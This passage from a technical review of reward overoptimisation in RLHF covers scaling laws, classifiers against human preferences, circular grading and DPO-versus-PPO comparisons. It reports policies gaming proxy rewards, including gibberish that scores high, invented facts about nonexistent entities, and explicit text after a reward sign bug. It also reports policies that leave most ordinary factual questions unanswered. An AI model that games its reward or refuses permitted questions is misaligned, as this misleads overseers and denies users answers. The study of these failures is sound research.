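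unmatched share = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%. But gold reward levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which limits how far the policy drifts. Their explanation is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since a policy that stops near the peak never reaches the decline.

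In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues found failures that no sentiment score could reveal by asking the trained policies about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and companies. Policies trained on a proxy built from Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, invented details in at least 97% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained on a proxy built from Meta's Llama did so in 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Both proxies were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs, so accuracy on such pairs is a poor guide to which fault a policy will learn to exploit.

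### How much the preference data allow

Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable reward depends on the number of labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the gain in gold reward grows with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence K or the log of the number of comparisons M.

The limit from K follows from the standard objective. The best policy's objective is beta × log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/beta) over the reference model's responses, and no other policy can exceed it:

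mean reward − beta × K ≤ beta × log Z

Suppose the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean mu and standard deviation sigma. Then log Z is mu/beta + sigma²/(2 × beta²). Substituting this and subtracting mu from both sides gives

gain in reward ≤ beta × K + sigma²/(2 × beta)

This is true for every positive beta, so the tightest limit comes from the beta that makes the right side smallest, which is sigma/√(2K). Both terms then equal sigma × √(K/2), and their sum is

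gain in reward ≤ sigma × √(2K)

The limit is 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats. Best-of-N with a perfect reward model comes close, since the highest of 8,192 normal draws is on average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved this limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. No algorithm can exceed the limit, though it can be higher for a reference model that produces exceptionally good responses more often.

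The limit from M comes from a simplified model of learning, which assumes that each response's reward is independent of the others. The labels therefore give no information about responses outside the dataset. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so a policy can do no better than find the highest-reward response among them, or among the share p that suits the prompt. The highest of 2pM normal draws is at most about sigma × √(2 × log(2pM)) above the mean, so the limit grows slowly as M increases.

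Adding data therefore raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2. Doubling the 3.8 gain would take about a trillion comparisons. The formula also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify optimising for about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. It doesn't give the right starting point, because nobody has measured p.

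### Testing the 2026 scaling law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot questions, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and divided them into 300 pairs per prompt, for 300,000 comparisons in total. Smaller datasets used fewer prompts, and the smallest had 600 comparisons from two prompts. They then used each proxy to pick the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any N up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

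For each combination of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, they fitted four curves to ten datasets of different sizes. The best case was the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N:

| Assumed growth of the highest gold reward | R-squared |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, because log M only doubles as M goes from 600 to 300,000, and a square root is almost a straight line over that range. Halfway along, the two curves differ by about 4% of the total rise. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fits better for the larger proxies by a small but statistically significant margin, while log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

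To test noisy labels, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The square-root-log curve still fitted well, with R-squared between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies, the only ones they tested with noise. These errors fall mostly on pairs with similar gold scores, so they should do less damage than the same number of errors spread evenly across all pairs.

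The good fit does not show that the theory's mechanism is correct. In the experiment, each response appears in only one pair. Under the theory's assumptions, the winner of such a pair is on average only 0.56 standard deviations better than a random response, and adding more pairs would never raise the gain above that. The real proxies also had to score new responses to new prompts. In the theory, the labels provide no information about these responses except through p, which was not measured. The proxies must therefore have learned general features of good answers, which the model of independent rewards leaves out. The number of prompts also increased with the number of comparisons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied questions.

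The gold scores weren't normally distributed either. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores were skewed towards low values. The researchers also used the gold reward to choose the best N for each proxy, which a developer with only human labels can't do.

Aouad and colleagues did not train policies or use new human labels, and they leave both to future work. Besides best-of-N, they tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 responses by exp(proxy score/beta), which gave nearly identical fits. But a trained policy can write responses that the reference model would almost never produce, and Gao and colleagues' policies drifted much further than 8 nats.

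## Where classifier scores and human preferences part

A gold reward model comes closer to human judgement than a sentiment classifier does, but both are substitutes for it. The simplest way to test a substitute is to train one policy on its scores and another on people's choices, then ask people which policy's outputs they prefer.

### A classifier against 5,000 human choices

Ziegler and colleagues ran this test on excerpts from books. They trained one policy on 5,000 choices by hired labellers, who picked the most positive and happy of four continuations, and the other using the product-review classifier. Three labellers then compared the two policies' continuations of each of 1,024 new excerpts. The majority preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of cases.

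The printed samples suggest why. In one excerpt, a character mentions a great story about a local politician. The classifier-trained policy continues with "I thought it was a great story", and another of its continuations recommends reading the story again. The human-trained policy describes the politician as a good man with a great smile. In another excerpt, three people approach a constable at a police station. The constable smiles in all three continuations from the human-trained policy, while one from the classifier-trained policy mentions a kidnapping.

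The classifier had learned how customers praise products, so the policy trained on its scores sometimes wrote like a customer. Labellers were instructed to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. The classifier had not been taught this last rule, but the reward model trained on human choices did learn it. When a bug reversed the sign of the reward during one run, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

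The 77% therefore reflects several differences. The classifier was trained on a different kind of text and measured a narrower quality than the labellers had in mind. A classifier trained on happy and unhappy fiction might have done much better. The judges also came from the same pool of labellers who supplied the training choices, which favoured the human-trained policy.

A rough estimate suggests that people would still have seen some improvement from training on the classifier. The human-trained policy beat the starting model in 88% of cases and beat the classifier-trained policy in 77%. If the Bradley-Terry formula applied to whole models, these win rates would correspond to leads of 1.99 and 1.21. The classifier-trained policy would then lead the starting model by 0.78 and win about 69% of the time. The estimate is rough because the formula need not hold for win rates averaged over many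 excerpts.

### Text unlike the classifier's training data

A classifier is most reliable on text similar to its training data. Optimisation searches for high scores anywhere, including in text that no reviewer would write, and the KL penalty limits this search.

Ziegler and colleagues printed samples of what their policy wrote without the penalty. It gave the same answer to every excerpt shown, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The average score was about 8 in log odds, which is a 99.97% probability of being positive under the classifier. When they added a bonus for entropy, the words varied between answers, but the text was still gibberish and scored just as high.

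The policies that Ramamurthy and colleagues trained without a KL limit didn't collapse this far. They repeated praise, but in proper sentences. One possible reason is that each token had to come from the policy's 50 most likely tokens, which made it harder for training to find strange words that happen to score well.

Even with the penalty in place, a policy can exploit errors that the classifier makes on ordinary-looking text. Rafailov and colleagues described the default classifier's rewards as "somewhat inaccurate". If a classifier's score is the true reward by definition, it can't be inaccurate, so they must have been comparing it with their own reading of the reviews. They give no error rate for either classifier. A better classifier makes the experiment more like the human task, but a poor one would have worked equally well for testing whether DPO can maximise a given function.

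Like classifiers, reward models trained on human labels make errors on unfamiliar text, and policies exploit those errors. An exploitable classifier is therefore realistic in that respect. Exploitation becomes a problem when the experimenter uses the same classifier to decide whether training worked.

### Circular grading

Suppose a classifier misclassifies sarcastic praise as real praise. It labels sarcastic reviews as preferred, so the policy learns to write them. The same classifier then gives the policy a high score, so the mistake appears in the results as success. A separate classifier trained on other data would probably catch the problem, and so would human raters.

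*Mix and Match* (2022) measures how large this effect can be. Its method leaves the language model's weights alone. It masks and replaces words repeatedly until the text satisfies both a language model and a sentiment classifier, so it optimises a classifier's score much as a policy does. The paper grades the results with this steering classifier and with a separate one. It also grades texts from PPLM, the method of *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which steers GPT-2 with a different classifier. The figures are the share of texts that each classifier assigned to the intended sentiment, where guessing would give 50%:

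| Length in tokens | Method | Steering classifier | Separate classifier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Mix and Match | 94.3% | 65.1% | 29.2 |
| 12 | PPLM | 71.7% | 58.0% | 13.7 |
| 20 | Mix and Match | 96.3% | 65.9% | 30.4 |
| 20 | PPLM | 74.5% | 57.6% | 16.9 |
| 50 | Mix and Match | 93.8% | 68.6% | 25.2 |
| 50 | PPLM | 73.6% | 60.7% | 12.9 |

PPLM never optimised the steering classifier's score, yet its texts also scored 13 to 17 points higher on that classifier than on the other one. About half of the gap for Mix and Match therefore seems to come from a general difference between the two classifiers on this kind of text, and the other half probably comes from Mix and Match exploiting the steering classifier.

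Mix and Match stays ahead of PPLM under both graders, but its lead shrinks from 20 points or more to about 8. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, the methods also compared roughly as before when a classifier trained on IMDb reviews graded the texts, but the differences between them were smaller. Circular grading seems more likely to exaggerate a method's lead than to create one, although these are only two examples, and both involve large differences.

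Another experiment in *Mix and Match* helps rule out the possibility that one classifier is simply stricter. When people rewrote Yelp reviews to reverse their sentiment, the steering classifier accepted 83.7% of the rewrites and the separate one accepted 85.6%. When the method rewrote the reviews with a heavy weight on the steering classifier, they accepted 97.5% and 90.0% respectively. The gap between their acceptance rates was therefore larger for text optimised for one of them than for human writing.

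In *Attribute Alignment* (2021), an apparent exception, the internal and external sentiment classifiers rated generated text similarly. That method learns from labelled examples and does not maximise a classifier's score, so there is less reason to expect the two classifiers' ratings to diverge.

The separate classifier can also be wrong. Both classifiers in *Mix and Match* were built on the text model BERT and trained on Yelp reviews, so they may share errors. If they do, even 65% is too high. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested reward models that earlier papers had used for training or grading. On a cleaned version of a public preference dataset, the best one, Starling-34B, picked the preferred response in 74% to 80% of pairs, depending on the subset. One based on GPT-J scored 45% on questions about harmlessness, which is below chance. Its scores also tracked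 human ratings poorly, while Starling-34B's tracked them reasonably well. GPT-4 decided which labels in the cleaned dataset were right, so these accuracies partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

Human raters avoid the shared-classifier problem, but they often disagree when two methods are close in quality. In Rafailov and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries, pairs of people agreed 65% of the time when comparing DPO with PPO, and 87% of the time when one set of summaries was much worse because it was sampled from PPO at a high temperature. It therefore takes many judgements to establish a modest difference between two good policies.

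### What one fixed score assumes

A sentiment experiment rests on the assumption that a single number measures everything that matters about a response. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) tested a reward that measures too little. They used PPO to train a model to maximise the length of its answers, giving it one point per hundred words. Every 500 steps, they scored the answers with Starling-34B as the gold reward model.

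When Kim and Seo used response length alone as the reward, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of training. When they multiplied length by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, the gold reward still fell eventually, but by less. Adding a measure of the response's relevance to the question largely prevented the fall. Relevance alone failed in much the same way as length alone.

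A narrow reward can agree with a broad one for a while. Kim and Seo point out that an earlier study, which found length alone to be an effective reward, stopped after at most 400 steps. Similarly, a slightly warmer movie review may please most readers, while a much warmer one doesn't. However, the gold reward in this experiment is another model, so it compares two automatic scores rather than an automatic score with human preferences.

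The standard objective uses a single number even when people supply the labels. But people have to combine several judgements into each choice, whereas a sentiment classifier measures only one trait. Ziegler and colleagues found that even honest labellers struggled to be consistent about summaries, because one summary might be more accurate and another more complete.

A classifier's standards stay fixed during training, but people's can change. In an early version of their system, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, and the ratings drifted during training as people got used to the policy's new output. Comparisons avoid part of this problem, since a uniform shift in standards leaves every choice unchanged. But people may also change their minds about what matters. A labeller who has read fifty gushing continuations might start to prefer a restrained one, which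 would break the assumption that a fixed reward underlies every Bradley-Terry choice. Experimenters can simulate random noise and groups with different tastes, but they have to decide in advance what form the inconsistency takes.

The texts are also often short, sometimes only 24 or 48 tokens. A person can judge one in a few seconds, without the shortcuts labellers seem to have used on summaries.

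This simplicity can lead to wrong conclusions about training. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained on labels for the starting model's output with policies that received fresh labels throughout training. On sentiment, people preferred each policy exactly half the time, but on summaries they preferred the policy with fresh labels in about two thirds of comparisons. A researcher who had tried only the sentiment task would have concluded that fresh labels weren't worth collecting.

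Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar result with unlikelihood training, one of their baselines. It was usable on movie reviews but produced long strings of the word "when" on Reddit summaries, so they left it out of the summary and dialogue experiments.

### DPO and PPO on other tasks

On movie reviews, DPO's frontier was above PPO's everywhere. Two larger comparisons from 2024 put PPO ahead on other tasks.

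Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method, since DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 on the worst dataset to 61.0 on the best.

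Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found much bigger differences, especially on programming problems. They also tried an iterated version of DPO, which trains on newly generated and newly labelled responses:

| Task | Measure | Starting model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Score from a reward model kept out of training | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
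| Introductory programming problems | Solved within five attempts | 38.6% | n/a | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems | Solved with 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, GPT-4 also preferred PPO's response to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

In the programming experiments, the reward is known. A program either passes the tests or it doesn't, and PPO received that result directly. DPO wins on movie reviews, where the reward is also known, but loses on programs. Human taste can't explain this difference, so a ranking can change from one known reward to another even when no human preferences are involved.

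One likely cause is where the preference pairs come from. In the movie-review recipe, the reference model writes both responses in every pair, so DPO trains on text that its policy might produce. Public preference datasets usually contain responses from other models. Xu and colleagues tested this on a safety dataset. When DPO started from a model trained on general instructions, the resulting model gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time, while PPO reached 99.5%. First fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Iterated DPO reached 99.9%, but its responses were much less helpful than PPO's.

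On the introductory programming problems, iterated DPO trained largely on programs the model had written itself and still performed worse than the starting model, so mismatched data can't be the whole explanation.

PPO's settings are another cause. Xu and colleagues began with batches of 64 responses, and PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the starting model. It reached 44.4% after they normalised the advantages (estimates of how much better a response did than expected), enlarged the batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. On dialogue, where PPO with poor settings had already achieved 94% of the improvement, the same changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

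A weak implementation can therefore look nearly perfect on one reward and fail badly on another. Small batches don't explain why PPO did worse on movie reviews, since Rafailov and colleagues used 1,024 responses per step and tuned their version further. But their result covers only one implementation and one fairly easy reward.

### Rankings that change with model size

A ranking may not survive a change of model even when the task stays the same. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using one software framework and one family of models. Besides DPO and IPO, the methods included KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, and SimPO, which drops the reference model and adjusts for length. The table gives the share of correct answers:

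| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO went from last to first and supervised fine-tuning from first to last. But much of the difference at 7 billion parameters comes from formatting. The table counts an answer only if it appears in the required format. Under a looser rule that looks for the answer anywhere, supervised fine-tuning gains 3.9 points and SimPO loses 4.9, leaving them at about 80.3% and 80.9%. Li also trained only a small set of added weights for the larger models. Li found that this made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but did not train the full 7-billion-parameter model.

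Even so, the reversal is a reason for caution about movie-review experiments, many of which use GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) or a smaller model. Their rankings of methods might not hold for larger models, whether the labels come from a classifier or from people.

Li also trained 20 methods from the DPO family five times each at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than DPO itself. But papers that introduce such variants often show them clearly ahead on movie reviews, as Ji and colleagues did with EXO and Amini and colleagues did with their offset. Both kinds of result can be right, because Li measured correct answers rather than reward at a given KL divergence. A variant could earn more reward at the same KL divergence and still have the same accuracy.

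The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 did not meet the strict threshold of 0.0026, which was corrected for 19 comparisons. Five runs per method were too few to rule out useful differences of a few points.

### AlpacaFarm's check against people

None of these studies trains the same methods on both simulated and human preferences and compares how the methods rank. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for instruction following in *AlpacaFarm*, but their simulated labeller was a pool of 13 differently prompted OpenAI models rather than a classifier. For training, they flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

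They started from LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned it on 10,000 example responses, and collected both simulated and human labels for pairs of its outputs. They then trained each method on simulated labels and graded it with simulated judges, and did the same with human labels and human judges. The win rates are against Davinci003, an OpenAI model:

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
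|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-N outputs) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The headline Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.98, where 1 means identical order. That figure includes existing systems such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which almost any judge would put near the top and the bottom. For the six models in the table with both win rates, the correlation is 0.94. The rankings of these six differ only in the order of the two supervised models and agree on the order of all four preference-based methods.

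This is the best evidence that a simulation can rank methods as people would, but it lacks the human results on DPO needed for the movie-review literature. DPO tied with PPO in the simulation, and Dubois and colleagues never trained or tested it with people. Before the human test, they also dropped two other methods that had done badly in development, so the test could not have shown whether the simulation underrated either of them.

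The results depended heavily on how the labeller was simulated. Dubois and colleagues also tried GPT-4 with a single prompt, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. When they trained on its labels, best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, but people preferred PPO. Dubois and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the labeller's consistency. Its labels differed from the majority of three repeated labels only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool. With such consistent labels, the learned proxies were good enough that overoptimisation never appeared.

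Preference labels from a sentiment classifier are perfectly consistent if the higher-scoring response always wins. Experiments that use such labels may therefore favour methods that optimise very hard, such as best-of-N with a large N. But consistency isn't the only factor, since Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even with deterministic labels, using proxies much smaller than their gold model.

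A simulation that ranks methods well doesn't necessarily train good models. In human evaluation, the PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels had a win rate of 43%, slightly below its starting model's 44%. PPO trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels reached 50%, even though those labels had given a misleading ranking of methods. PPO trained on human labels reached 55%.

AlpacaFarm's validation is limited to one base model and fairly simple, single-turn instructions. The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers, chosen because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The crowdworkers and the simulated labellers both tended to prefer longer responses, which may explain some of the agreement between them.

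### A test of optimisers

The best defence of the sentiment set-up is that it was built to test optimisers, not to model human values. Ziegler and colleagues called their mock reward "complex but somewhat artificial" and studied human preferences in separate experiments. Rafailov and colleagues used movie reviews to measure how efficiently DPO trades reward against KL divergence, and used summaries and dialogue for their other experiments. On this view, the 77% is no objection, because when people dislike a policy that scores highly on the classifier, the problem is with the reward rather than the optimiser.

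An experimenter who asks only how well a method maximises a function should grade it with that function. For this purpose, using the same classifier as both reward and grader is harmless, and the complaint that sentiment is not what people want does not apply. A paper that describes the result as better or more positive writing needs a separate grader.

The defence is weaker when a paper recommends one optimiser over another for general use. How well an optimiser works depends on the reward, the source of the pairs, the size of the model and the settings. A method that loses on an easy task may still win on a harder one. PPO lost to DPO on movie reviews even with direct access to the classifier's score, but beat it on competition programming with direct access to test results.
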